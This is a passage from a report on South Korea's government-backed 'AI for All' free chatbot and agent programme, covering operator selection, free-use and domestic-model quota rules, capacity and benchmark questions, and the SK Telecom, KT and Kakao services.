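# South Korea's AI for All programme: its rollout and its reception as a model for other governments

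## What AI for All is and how it reached its December launch

AI for All (모두의 AI, also translated "AI for Everyone") is a South Korean government programme to give every resident free AI chatbots and agents built mainly on Korean models. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) runs it. Three consortia build and operate the services, led by the telecom operators SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, the company behind the KakaoTalk messenger. On 6 December 2026, the services were available only as test versions to a limited group of people, and the companies were making final checks for a joint launch on 15 December.

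SK Telecom will offer A.dot All (에이닷올), Kakao will offer Toktok Baksa (톡톡박사, "Doctor Toktok") and KT will offer Ieum Cube (이음큐브), according to *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026). Each service will display the AI for All brand beside its own name on screen. All three companies had preferred that brand to the other candidates.

### What the companies have to build

Officials explained the requirements to bidders at a briefing in July, and 안 (2026) reported their answers in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯"*. Every operator must provide a general-purpose chatbot, like ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers everyday questions, searches for information and drafts documents. It must also provide a public-service agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, such as making a booking, an application or a payment. A chatbot could explain the rules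 for a welfare benefit, but the ministry wants the public-service agent to alert people who may qualify without being asked, check the conditions and file the application. Operators must also propose specialised agents of their own.

Companies measure the computing an AI service uses by counting tokens, the small units of text, often a word or part of one, that AI models read and write. Most large AI models run on chips called GPUs, and the government is supplying the three consortia with 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs this year.

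Under the programme, a domestic model is a Korean model that meets the government's standard of independent development. The official at the briefing gave training from scratch, rather than adapting someone else's finished model, as an example of what the standard requires. Domestic models must do at least half the work in each service.

A closed beta tests an unfinished service with a limited group of invited users. AI for All has not had an open beta, which anyone could join.

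### The government's reasons

At a government meeting on fiscal strategy on 13 July, Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and science minister, said that the whole population should learn AI as it learns Hangeul (the Korean alphabet) and arithmetic, and should use it without strain (정, 2026, *연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*). South Korea teaches both subjects to every child at public expense, so the comparison implies that the state should pay for AI too. Bae's longer-term aim was for everyone to have an AI agent from 2027 onwards.

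The government also wants to narrow the gap between people who can pay for good AI and people who cannot. In *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*, Kim and Han (2026) report that about 23 million people in South Korea use generative AI and only some 2 million of them pay. The programme is chiefly for the other 21 million, who use the restricted free versions of foreign services. These numbers are rough. *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, cites the market research firm Wiseapp-Retail, which counted nearly 23 million users in February for ChatGPT alone and found that roughly half of the country's 51 million people use generative AI apps.

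The figures leave out the half of the population that used no such app. Price is unlikely to be what keeps most of them away, since ChatGPT already has a free version. A free Korean chatbot helps a student who keeps hitting the daily limit on a foreign one, but it does less for a pensioner who finds apps difficult, for whom ease of access will probably matter more than price. SK Telecom's plan to let people reach its agents by ordinary phone call and text message addresses this difficulty.

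The programme is also meant to protect users against decisions by foreign companies. Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, an article on the government's website, warns that these companies could raise subscription fees or end their services, and notes that they already strictly limit free use. Kim and Han likewise describe the aim as guaranteeing access in case foreign companies later raise prices or restrict use. According to a mid-July summary by 정 (2026), *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다*, the ministry's work plan for the second half of 2026 mentions American controls on access to AI as a further reason for the country to have strong models of its own.

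Ministers hope for an industrial benefit too. More Korean users should mean better Korean models, and better models should attract more users.

These aims call for different measures of success, which makes the programme harder to judge. As insurance, AI for All could succeed with relatively few users, as long as the services work and could take on many more people if a foreign firm withdrew. To improve Korean models, it needs heavy daily use from people who have ChatGPT on their phones. Bae has publicly chosen the harder measure. When the project formally began in September, he warned that AI for All would fail without a clear difference from foreign services, as 안 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패"*.

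### How the ministry chose three operators

"AI for All" began as a general pledge by President Lee Jae Myung. *South Korea picks elite teams in major step toward sovereign AI ecosystem* (Yoo, 2025) used the phrase in that sense in August 2025, when the government picked five consortia to develop Korean foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. The project for a free public service came about a year later and relies on models from that effort, among others.

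The science ministry opened the call for proposals on 13 July 2026 and gave bidders until 11 August. It promised to select two or three private companies by August and to have the full chatbot running before the end of the year, according to *South Korea unveils plan for free, unlimited homegrown AI chatbot service* (2026), a summary of the ministry's official statement by the regulatory news service MLex. Kim and Han explain that the government wanted more than one operator so that no single company would hold a monopoly.

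At the briefing on 21 July, officials of the ministry and of the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which administers the programme, took questions from companies. The officials expected about ten bids. A company without a model of its own could apply, as long as it used enough of other Korean firms' models. Asked how the ministry would measure performance, Lee Jong-geun, an official in its AI policy planning division, said users' experience mattered more than technical benchmark scores. Lee said people would not use a poor service, so the number of users would be the deciding measure. Lee also thought that, after a yearly review, the ministry should consider replacing an operator that attracted very few users.

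Six consortia applied, fewer than officials had expected. The Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao* reported the count on 18 August and noted that Naver Cloud, part of the country's best-known internet group, was not among them. Five of the six passed the document review and were to present their plans on 27 August, according to Money Today's *A 'Everyone's AI' that everyone can use as easily as Hangul* (2026). The ministry announced three winners on the morning of 28 August. According to Financial News' *SK Telecom, Kakao, and KT Selected for 'Everyone's AI' Project* (2026), reviewers used the documents to assess the models and services, and the plans for using the GPUs and the infrastructure. In the presentations, which included videos of prototypes, they assessed convenience, strategies for winning users, and measures for quality and safety.

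How well each bidder did on these points remains unknown. Nam (2026) reported in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* that the ministry withheld scores and rankings at the applicants' request. The omission matters because, under the July plan, the top-ranked of three winners was to get twice as many GPUs as either of the others.

| Lead firm | Some of the partners | Models it plans to use |
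|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Liner (AI search), Tmap Mobility (navigation), Shinhan Card, Hana Card | Its own A.X K2, plus models from Upstage, Motif Technologies and LG AI Research |
| KT | Upstage, Motif Technologies, Rebellions (AI chips), Daum (web portal), Musinsa (fashion retail), Zigbang (property listings), the Korea Educational Broadcasting System | Its own Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, plus models from Upstage and Motif Technologies |
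| Kakao | LG AI Research, LG Uplus, LG Electronics, FuriosaAI (AI chips), Seoul National University Hospital, Shinhan Bank | Its own Kanana, plus models from LG AI Research |

The three groups compete for users but also depend on each other's partners, because the programme requires every operator to use models from other Korean developers. Upstage and Motif Technologies, which belong to KT's consortium, also supply SK Telecom, as does LG AI Research, which is in Kakao's group. All three of the country's large telecom companies are in the project, with LG Uplus as a member of Kakao's group.

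Naver stayed out of the programme, although Kim and Han had named it in July as a likely participant. The company told reporters that it had considered a bid but chose to concentrate on its existing AI business. Nam also gives less official reasons. Naver reportedly worried that the tight timetable and the requirement to use other firms' models would leave it with too little return on its investment, and it already offers free AI services on its own platforms. In January the government had dropped Naver from its foundation model project over doubts about how independent the company's model was, and Nam suggests that Naver did not want to risk a second setback. The programme now has to reach the whole population without the company that Nam calls Korea's largest mobile platform operator.

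A Kakao vice-president, Kim Se-woong, said in October that the terms of the call made it hard for firms with impaired capital to become formal members. A firm's capital is impaired when losses have eaten into the money its shareholders put in, as has happened at many start-ups. Kakao set up a separate alliance so that these firms could still contribute.

### From a September beta to a December launch

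The July plan called for a beta in late September and a full launch in December, less than four months after the choice of operators. When a questioner at the briefing asked whether this timetable was too tight, Lee Jong-geun agreed that it was, but said the companies would build services on existing models and would not have to develop new ones. That defence is fair for the chatbot but weaker for the public-service agent, which also has to work with government systems.

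On 18 August the ministry's schedule still had the beta at the end of September, but by the kickoff meeting on 4 September it had moved to October. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reported the new date but gave no reason for the change. *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation to Simultaneously Launch 'AI for Everyone' Service* (Han and Shin, 2026) specified that the October test would be closed to the public.

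Reports disagree about what happened on 16 October. Two days earlier, 김 (2026) wrote in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*, citing the ministry and the three companies, that the government would hold its first check of the beta services behind closed doors that day, and that this was not a release to ordinary users. Early on the morning of 16 October, 유 (2026) wrote in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*, citing industry sources, that the closed beta was starting that day, at first for staff of the member companies and of public bodies.

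The two accounts are compatible, and 16 October was probably both the ministry's first inspection and the first day of user testing. Both reporters were describing plans for the day, so neither article proves that everything went ahead on time. The beta did go ahead, as 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*, found it running on 1 December, still for people involved in the services.

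The restriction to insiders probably matters more than the delay of a little over two weeks, which is minor for a project of this kind. At the July briefing the ministry had let the companies decide what form the beta would take. One that was ready could have opened its service to the whole population from September, and the others could have widened access in stages. With a closed test, most people outside the project will get their first chance to try the services on 15 December, all at once. Bae warned the companies at the kickoff that users could be badly disappointed by their first experience if the new services looked much like what telecom and platform firms already offered. Yoon Hyun-sang, SK Telecom's head of planning for its A.dot assistant, said in October that the company would rather release quickly and improve the product from customers' reactions than spend a long time perfecting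 it, but most of those reactions will now have to come after the launch.

Bae told the Cabinet on 1 December that the services would launch on 15 December, and the ministry confirmed the date publicly the next day. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026) reports that users will get agents connected to government systems alongside the chatbots. Bae also told the Cabinet that the ministry would add public services step by step and that the services might not reach their finished form until the end of 2027. A "red team" was searching the services for weaknesses before the launch, and the ministry was forming another team to handle comments from the public.

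When Bae named free access as the programme's main attraction at the same Cabinet meeting, President Lee replied that giving the service away was "not very desirable", 김 (2026) reported in *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*. He suggested giving people AI vouchers instead, so that companies would earn more when more people chose them, and paying users a "data dividend" for the data their use produces. Lee put these forward as ideas for the ministry to study, two weeks before the free services were to open.

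## The rules on free use and Korean models

The companies had already built their services around free access when President Lee questioned it at the Cabinet meeting on 1 December. The July call requires each consortium to offer its general-purpose chatbot and the essential functions of its public-service agent free and without limits on use. Companies may charge for specialised services and advanced functions or show advertising in them, according to 안's report from the July briefing.

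### What has to be free

The ministry left room for charges because agents use more tokens as they become more capable. According to ZDNet Korea's *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다* (2026), companies may develop their own sources of income as long as these do not harm the public character of the services. But 김 (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동···"전 국민 '1인 1에이전트' 시대 만들 것"* that they must discuss any business model for advanced functions with the government.

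It is unclear which functions count as essential, and the ministry does not appear to have published a list. Applying for a childcare allowance presumably counts, but using an agent to compare private insurance policies may not. The rule's Korean wording could even mean that only the chatbot's essential functions have to be free, in which case an operator could sell, say, long research reports by subscription.

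"Unlimited" cannot be literally true either, because every operator has a fixed number of chips. In July, Nam (2026) estimated what 256 of the government's GPUs could handle, in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*. By Nvidia's figures, one of these chips produces about 10,000 output tokens a second running Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If each user receives 50 tokens a second, one chip serves 200 people at once, and 256 chips serve about 51,000. Nam then assumed that people ask four questions a day, answers average 500 tokens, and peak demand is six times the daily average. On those assumptions, the chips could support about 18.4 million daily users.

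The result depends heavily on the assumption that each person asks four questions a day. If each person asked forty, the capacity would fall to about 1.8 million users. Nam also warns that each chip would serve far fewer people when running the Korean models that have more than 500 billion parameters, and that free, unlimited access could attract heavy workloads from people who now pay for foreign AI.

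In practice, "unlimited" probably means that users can ask any number of questions. It does not guarantee speed or quality. An operator can still make people wait at busy times, shorten the answers or send more questions to a smaller, cheaper model. Nam sees a dilemma between maintaining quality and keeping the service free and unlimited. A switch to a smaller model is also harder for users to notice than the daily limit on a free foreign chatbot.

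Telecom operators usually handle this problem with fair-use terms, which let them slow the connections of the heaviest users on "unlimited" plans. Neither the ministry nor the three companies appear to have published such terms for AI for All.

### How the two quotas work

At least 50% of the AI in each service must be domestic, and at least 30% must come from domestic models that other companies developed. Services may use foreign models only for tasks that Korean models handle poorly, such as difficult reasoning or multimodal work, which combines text with images or sound.

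In July the ministry had not decided which unit to use to measure Korean models' share of the service. Lee Jong-geun, the ministry official who answered bidders' questions, said it was considering output tokens, which count the text a model writes but not the text it reads. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose Korean models answer 90 of 100 requests with 300 tokens each, and a foreign reasoning model answers the 10 hardest with 3,000 tokens each. Korean models handle 90% of the requests but write only 27,000 of the 57,000 tokens, or 47%, so the service would break a rule based on output tokens. If the ministry does adopt that measure, operators will have to watch their hardest questions closely, because those produce the longest answers.

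Reports also conflict on how the quotas combine. 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*, writes that the guide for applicants set a minimum of 80% domestic models, the sum of the 50% and 30% quotas. Kim and Han also give 80%. Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, mentions only the 50%. But Lee Jong-geun said at the briefing that a company without its own model could take 50% from other Korean developers and would then also meet the 30% requirement, which is possible only if the 30% is part of the 50%.

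Foreign models could produce up to half of the output by Lee's account, but no more than a fifth under an 80% minimum. A written guide would normally carry more weight than a spoken answer, but Lee spoke for the ministry that runs the programme, and the published reports do not settle which figure applies.

In a hypothetical mix that complies on either reading of the rules, SK Telecom's own model would write 50 million of every 100 million tokens, models from other Korean firms 35 million and a foreign model 15 million. The domestic share would be 85% and the share of other Korean firms 35%. If SK Telecom's own model fell to 25 million tokens and the foreign model rose to 40 million, the domestic share would be 60%, enough for Lee's version of the rule but not for an 80% minimum. A service could also break the rules without a foreign model. If SK Telecom's model wrote 80 million tokens and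 other Korean models 20 million, the other firms' share would be too low, because an operator's own model can write no more than 70% of the tokens.

The dispute over whether the figure is 50% or 80% may matter little this year. 박 reports that bidders scored higher if they planned to use more domestic AI, and that they had to keep foreign models to the "minimum necessary". All the models the winning consortia named in August were Korean.

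### Which models count as domestic

The programme takes its test from the government's foundation model project, a contest in which the ministry eliminates teams in stages. The central requirement is training "from scratch", meaning the developer sets all the model's parameters through its own training. Digital Today reports that in the first round the ministry did not recognise foreign models that a team had only fine-tuned, or adjusted with a little extra training.

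A model can pass this test even if its developer lost the contest. Lee Jong-geun told bidders that elimination did not in itself mean a model lacked independence, and that a model could count as domestic if the company judged that it currently met the standard. The company that benefits therefore makes at least the first judgement, and Lee did not say who would check it.

The ruling matters because three of the six developers behind the three services are no longer in the contest or never reached its main round. In January, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI and kept SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage, according to Digital Today's *Additional call for Dokpamoh project receives applications*. Motif Technologies joined later and was eliminated in August. KT and Kakao had failed at the presentation stage, as 박 noted shortly before bidding for AI for All closed.

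| Developer | Models | Service led by | Position in the state contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | SK Telecom | Passed the second round |
| LG AI Research | EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 | Kakao; SK Telecom (K-EXAONE 2.0 only) | Passed the second round |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2; Solar Pro 4 and Solar Mini 4 | SK Telecom (Open 2); KT (Pro 4 and Mini 4) | Passed the second round |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | SK Telecom, KT | Eliminated in August 2026 |
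| KT | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | KT | Did not reach the main round |
| Kakao | Kanana | Kakao | Did not reach the main round |

Nam listed most of these models when the ministry announced the winners. Solar Mini 4 was added later. According to 안 (2026), in *"여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥*, Upstage presented it in October as the quick and cheap companion to Solar Pro 4.

Naver's case would have been harder to settle because, according to Nam, the doubts about its independence concerned the data behind its model. Lee's assurance to eliminated firms would help such a company only if it could answer those doubts. Naver did not bid, so the ministry has not had to decide.

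### How good the Korean models are

The best public comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into a single index. In August Motif 3 scored 47, the highest of the four models then in the state contest, as Kim (2026), in *Top AAII Motif Eliminated*, reported. The contest models of SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage therefore all scored lower. Motif 3 also led in six of nine categories, while Upstage and SK Telecom led in two each, according to Kim (2026), in *Motif Ranks First in 'AA' Category in Dokpamo's Second Evaluation*. (These add up to ten, so there must have been a tie.)

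The ministry still eliminated Motif the next day. Kim had expected "real-world usability" to decide the final ranking, and the outcome suggests that something other than the index did. Eliminating Motif fits the ministry's view that users' experience matters more than test scores, but it leaves the Korean model with the best score in only a supporting role in AI for All.

By comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on the same index in late October, ranking first ahead of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 models, according to 마 (2026) in *"클로드·GPT-6도 제쳤다"…구글, 차세대 최강 AI '제미나이 4 카본' 공개*.

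The best Korean model's score of 47 and the best foreign model's 59 are not directly comparable, so they do not show that the Korean model reaches 80% of the foreign one's level. Artificial Analysis revised its index in early September, after the Korean score and before the foreign one, and the Korean model might have scored differently on the new scale. The company's co-founder George Cameron said in an interview with 장 (2026), *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, that the revision was not a reaction to any particular event. The Korean developers have also had months to improve their models since August. The August ranking covered only the models in the contest, which left out KT's Mi:dm and Kakao's Kanana, the operators' own models in two of the three services.

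Still, there is little doubt that Korean models trail foreign ones. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company 42Maru, told ZDNet Korea in August that they still fell short in both benchmark results and the public's assessments of usability. The government seems to agree. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026) describes doubts in the ministry about spreading GPUs and other support over several teams, and a possible move to put everything into one large model. Part of the concern is that Korean models are smaller. LG has expanded K-EXAONE to 750 billion parameters and SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion, while Kim reports that leading foreign models have passed a trillion and are growing towards two or three trillion. More parameters do not guarantee better answers, but they do show that the foreign companies can afford more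 computing.

### The 90% statement

At the Cabinet meeting on 1 December, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said that AI for All had reached 90% of the performance of the paid versions of foreign AI. Bae argued that people would switch because the service came close to versions they now have to pay for, whereas one that only matched the free versions would have no advantage.

Song, who reported the remark, does not say which foreign product was used, what the test was or who ran it. "Paid version" could mean the cheapest ChatGPT subscription or a plan that costs many times more and includes a stronger model. The figure could be a ratio of benchmark scores, a share of tasks completed or a measure of which answers people preferred. It could refer to one of the three services, the best of them or an average. If the companies or the ministry measured it, they had an obvious interest in the result.

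Even a carefully measured 90% could affect some users more than others. Suppose a paid foreign chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A service with 90% of that score answers 81 correctly, so it makes 19 mistakes instead of 10. A student who wants help with an essay might hardly notice, but someone who relies on the service to check whether they qualify for a benefit would meet almost twice as many errors.

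Bae had been more cautious six days earlier, on 25 November. After trying the service, Bae told reporters that it was better than expected and could compete with American services "to some degree", 안 reported. Neither report explains the basis for the later percentage.

The figure is also below the government's own target, though the two may not be comparable. When the ministry launched its foundation model contest in 2025, it asked teams to aim for at least 95% of the performance of global models released in the previous six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*. Digital Today reported a similar target in the call for an additional team in January 2026. That target gives a date range for the foreign models, which the December statement does not. Most people cannot yet try the service, and until someone publishes a test that names its products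 and questions, the 90% figure is best treated as a minister's promotional claim.

### Whether the quotas are worth their cost

Minister Bae said the programme's core objective is to raise South Korea's own abilities in foundation models, agents and NPUs, which are chips designed only for AI calculations, Edaily reported. A government that only wanted to give people free AI could buy access to the best foreign model and skip the quotas.

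The quotas serve this aim by creating demand. Korean developers can build capable models and still struggle to find customers, because buyers want to see that others have already used the product. Ko Byoung-chul, a professor of computer engineering at Keimyung University, made this point about the 2027 AI budget in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). Ko wants the government to become the first customer of Korean AI companies to give them the sales record they need. A firm such as Upstage, whose models will run in two national services, should find it easier to win its next contract.

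But the rules guarantee only that models are used, not that their developers are paid. Lee Jong-geun told bidders that they could meet the quota for other firms' models by paying for access, negotiating the rights or taking a model that its developer had released as open source. An operator that chose a free open-source model could comply without paying its developer. The developer would gain a reputation and perhaps some feedback, but neither would fund its next round of training.

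Ko also warned that if the state itself builds chatbots for the public, it may take customers away from private companies, and said it should buy commercial Korean services instead. AI for All only partly avoids this problem, because private companies build and own the services but the state supports them. The arrangement protects members of the three consortia, but a Korean start-up outside them that sells its own chatbot will have to compete with three free ones.

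The other argument for the quotas is insurance against foreign companies or governments cutting off access. But the rules reserve foreign models for work that Korean ones do poorly, so an operator that used them would lose abilities it could not replace if access were cut off. The quotas give real insurance only if Korean models improve enough to make this exception unnecessary.

The main objection is that users get a weaker product. Kim Dong-hwan said in August that the most important question was whether the companies could raise quality far enough by December, when they would have to compete directly with foreign models. In the presentations used to select operators, ZDNet Korea reports, bidders could earn 50 points for accessibility and their plans to win users, but only 30 for quality, stability and security together, and 20 for their contribution to the Korean AI industry. The requirement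 to use other firms' models could also lower quality, because an operator whose own model is the best Korean one for a task may have to give some of that work to a worse one.

Supporters of the quotas have several answers. The exception for difficult reasoning and images lets operators use foreign models where the gap matters most. For most users, the alternative is a free foreign version with daily limits, which is easier to match than a subscription. Operators can also change models as better ones appear. Cha Kyung-hoon, who leads KT's agent platform team, said in October that KT's system could add new Korean models without much difficulty. The companies also have a financial reason to care about quality, since the government will vary their subsidies with usage and the number of users, according to Financial News' *'AI for All' Government Subsidies to be Differentiatedly Distributed to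 3 Companies* (2026).

These answers are fairly convincing for everyday questions, where a somewhat weaker model may be enough. They are less convincing for agents, because an agent that must complete ten steps in a row can fail at any of them, so small differences in reliability add up. The subsidy rule can also push operators only as far as the available Korean models allow.

The quotas apply only to the operators. People who find AI for All disappointing can keep using ChatGPT, so a poor model would do more damage to the programme's user numbers than to these people. It would mainly harm people who have no other AI service to compare it with, such as an older person who reaches SK Telecom's agent by telephone and takes its answer as correct.

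## The three services and what their agents do

All three services are built around a general-purpose chatbot, so each should handle a question about tomorrow's weather or a request for a polite letter to a landlord in much the same way. The services differ in how people reach them and in how their agents carry out tasks.

An agent can book a table or claim an allowance only if a person or another computer system accepts its request. The request usually goes through an API, an interface between programs, but many restaurants and public offices have no API that outside companies can use. SK Telecom wants its agent to telephone them instead. KT is placing its AI inside shopping and property websites that already hold the information people want, and Kakao is inviting outside developers to build their own connections.

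### SK Telecom's A.dot All

People will be able to use A.dot All through an app or a website, by text message, or by calling a designated number, which an AI answers. People who call or text won't need an app, according to 최 and 윤 (2026), in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*. SKT's August plan for the chatbot covered conversation, search, summaries, document and image analysis, and calendar help, according to 서 (2026), in *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산*.

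Telephone access has drawbacks too. Someone using the app can compare five restaurants side by side or open the web page behind an answer. A caller hears the options one at a time, has to remember them, and cannot easily check where the information came from.

Yoon Hyun-sang, SK Telecom's A.dot planning head, used a restaurant booking to illustrate the company's plans at a seminar in Seoul in October, 김 reported. In his example, a user wants a table for four on Friday evening. The agent looks for suitable restaurants, the user picks one, and the agent calls it from the user's own number. It tells the owner that it is an AI agent acting for the user and asks whether the restaurant has room for four at that time. It can also ask about parking, a separate room or whether the user may bring a dog. If the owner says yes, the table is booked. Yoon did not explain how the user receives the confirmation.

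Yoon said the agent telephones restaurants, even though booking platforms have APIs, because an API handles only the requests its owner has provided for, while a conversation can cover anything the user cares about. A call can also reach a restaurant that has never joined a booking platform. Using the customer's own number probably helps too, because the restaurant owner sees an ordinary mobile number and can ring the customer back if, for example, the kitchen closes early on Friday.

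The booking can still go wrong if the owner hangs up on a machine or mishears the time. If the owner offers 7:30 instead of 7:00, the agent must either know whether the user would accept or hang up and ask. If the restaurant wants a deposit, the booking also involves a payment. Yoo Kyung-sang, the head of SK Telecom's AI business, argued in a company column in August that the share of tasks completed from start to finish matters more than the accuracy of single answers, because errors add up (summarised in 안 (2026), *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야"*). A booking with six independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time would succeed about 74% of the time.

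SK Telecom wants to use the same method for other errands. In a prototype built with Goodoc, a medical-services company in its consortium, the user finds a hospital that is open at night and the agent phones to ask how many people are waiting, which a web search would not show. Kim Ji-hoon, who runs SK Telecom's AI business division, described the prototype to 서 (2026), in *[모두의 AI②] SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"*. The navigation company Tmap Mobility would supply directions. The agent could also phone a relative to say the user will be home late and ask whether the family needs anything from the shops.

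An AI agent's calls become much harder when the other side needs to know who is asking, which a phone company usually does, unlike a restaurant. 안 reported on 26 November that SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus and Naver had recently restricted AI agents from dealing with their customer centres on a user's behalf. The companies were responding to services such as Pickle, which already makes such calls, and said they could not verify that the account holder had authorised the agent. A human representative can show a power of attorney and an identity card, but companies have no agreed way to check what a user has allowed an AI to do. Some agents had also repeated their questions and kept other customers waiting. Staff will still answer an agent's general questions, but they ring the account holder directly when they need to confirm identity.

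SK Telecom is building an agent to phone other organisations, while its own call centre limits what such agents can do. If other organisations set the same limits, A.dot All could find out when a shop closes but could not cancel a gym membership. It could save the user some time on hold, but the user would have to take over the call to cancel.

Issuing official documents is better suited to automation because the process includes an identity check. SK Telecom is developing a function to issue 83 kinds of certificate by linking Government24, the state's online portal for public services, with PASS, an identity-verification service. If the 83 include proof of residence, a user who needs it for a bank loan would presumably ask for it in conversation, confirm their identity through PASS and receive the document from Government24. People who are comfortable online can already get many certificates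 from the portal, so they would mostly gain convenience. People who find the portal confusing would gain more, though it is unclear how a caller without a smartphone would complete the PASS check.

SK Telecom sends each request to a model according to its difficulty and type. Kim Ji-hoon said, for example, that nobody needs an expensive model to answer "hello". The company is testing its own A.X K2 against models from Upstage, Motif Technologies and LG AI Research on conversation, reasoning and carrying out tasks, and gives each kind of work to the model that does it best. A cover letter might go to one model and small talk to another. Kim wants a request that now takes 100 tokens to take 50 or even 20. Kim reads the programme's quotas as leaving a fifth of the work for foreign models, but SK Telecom intends to try using only Korean ones first.

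The phone calls were still in development in October, and in late November 최 and 윤 described both the calls and the certificates as plans. SK Telecom does not appear to have promised either for the first day.

### KT's Ieum Cube

"Ieum" (이음) means a join or a link. Ieum Cube will have its own app and website, and KT will also offer it on television. KT's main idea, which it calls Ieum Inside, is that people should be able to use the AI without opening a separate service. They can call it up on websites they already use, including the portal Daum, the price-comparison site Danawa, the property site Zigbang and the fashion shop Musinsa.

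In one of KT's examples, a person shopping for a window-mounted air conditioner on Danawa opens the AI with a floating button on the page and describes the room and the window. The AI recommends models that would fit, compares their prices, power consumption and main features, and leads the user on to a purchase. KT showed this example in September, according to 서 (2026), in *KT "'모두의 AI'로 검색·쇼핑·공공 연결…국산 AI 5종 최적 활용"*, and again in October. With an ordinary chatbot, the user would have to check with a shop that the price was still right. The AI on Danawa works beside the current listings, which should make outdated prices less likely.

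The links are supposed to run both ways, so a person who asks Ieum Cube about flats in a certain district should get actual listings from Zigbang. Companies outside the consortium can also apply to add the button, and KT will give them a software kit. The service is limited to its partners, so someone who shops on a site without the button still has to copy details between windows, and a comparison built on one partner's data may miss a cheaper offer elsewhere.

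KT also wants Ieum Cube to remember earlier conversations, interests and habits so that it can offer help unasked. In a KT video, the AI reminds a self-employed delivery driver that a vehicle inspection is due, finds a nearby inspection centre, helps with the booking and puts the date in the calendar. In October KT said the December version would include personalised reminders and a tool that uses technology from the developer NC AI to turn a picture of a character into a 3D model.

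Lee Jin-hyung, who heads the KT division responsible for the project, said in September that the AI would tell people which public benefits they could claim at their stage of life. Where the government has opened an API, the agent can also file the application or fetch the document. Where it has not, the user has to finish in a government app. For the closed beta, KT planned a simpler service that would explain a support scheme and who qualifies for it, then link to Government24 or another official page, as 안 reported from a KT briefing on 7 October. With forms, the first version would mostly explain how to fill them in, to limit its use of personal data.

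#### How the token factory divides the work

KT runs its models on a system it calls the "token factory", which connects models from five Korean companies, including KT, and chooses among them for each request. Upstage's Solar is the main model. Motif's model handles very long texts, NC AI's handles 3D and sound, KT's handles combined text and images, and Saltlux's specialises in public services.

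Upstage supplies Solar in two sizes. The smaller, cheaper Solar Mini 4 identifies what a straightforward question is about and sorts it, while the larger Solar Pro 4 handles complicated documents and reasoning. A question about the weather would stay with Mini, and a request to compare two rental contracts would go to Pro. Users see only one service and will not normally know which model wrote the answer.

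The saving depends on the system sorting questions correctly. A question about a parent's pension can look short and simple but depend on three exceptions in the rules. If the system mistakes a hard question for an easy one, the small model may give a fluent but wrong answer, and the user has no reason to suspect a better model was available. If it mistakes an easy question for a hard one, KT pays for computing it did not need.

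The token factory also shortens the text that models have to read, stores work it can reuse and spreads tasks between GPUs and Korean-made AI chips. Lee Jin-hyung said the token factory would let 100 GPUs do the work of about 121. This company estimate matches the target KT gave a month later, an improvement of at least 20%.

#### One login instead of many

At launch, people will sign in to Ieum Cube with a Daum account. Partners such as Musinsa have their own accounts, so an agent could show a user a jacket from Musinsa but could not use the address and payment details in the user's Musinsa account without a separate login.

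KT plans to remove this obstacle in the first half of 2027 with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one service act for a user in another. The user approves the connection once, and the partner gives Ieum Cube a digital key that allows certain actions. The agent sends the key with each request, so KT never needs the user's password for the partner's site. The user or the partner can cancel the key later. Lee Kyung-nam, who leads search at Daum, said that a single login would then cover all the services of KT and its partners.

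Until then, many of KT's more ambitious examples will probably have gaps. In one, the agent plans a trip, finds a place to stay, books it, enters it in the calendar and sends a reminder. But in September, hotel and restaurant booking firms were among the five to seven companies still asking to join. Lee Jin-hyung said new partners would be hard to add in December and would join from February or March.

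### Kakao's Toktok Baksa

Kakao's advantage is that nearly everyone in the country already has KakaoTalk. Users can open Toktok Baksa from the friends tab or chat list and talk to a character named Boksimi (복심이). 변 (2026) reported in *카카오, '모두의 AI' 연내 출시…MAU 500만명 목표* that the service runs on the web, so people can also open it directly in a browser.

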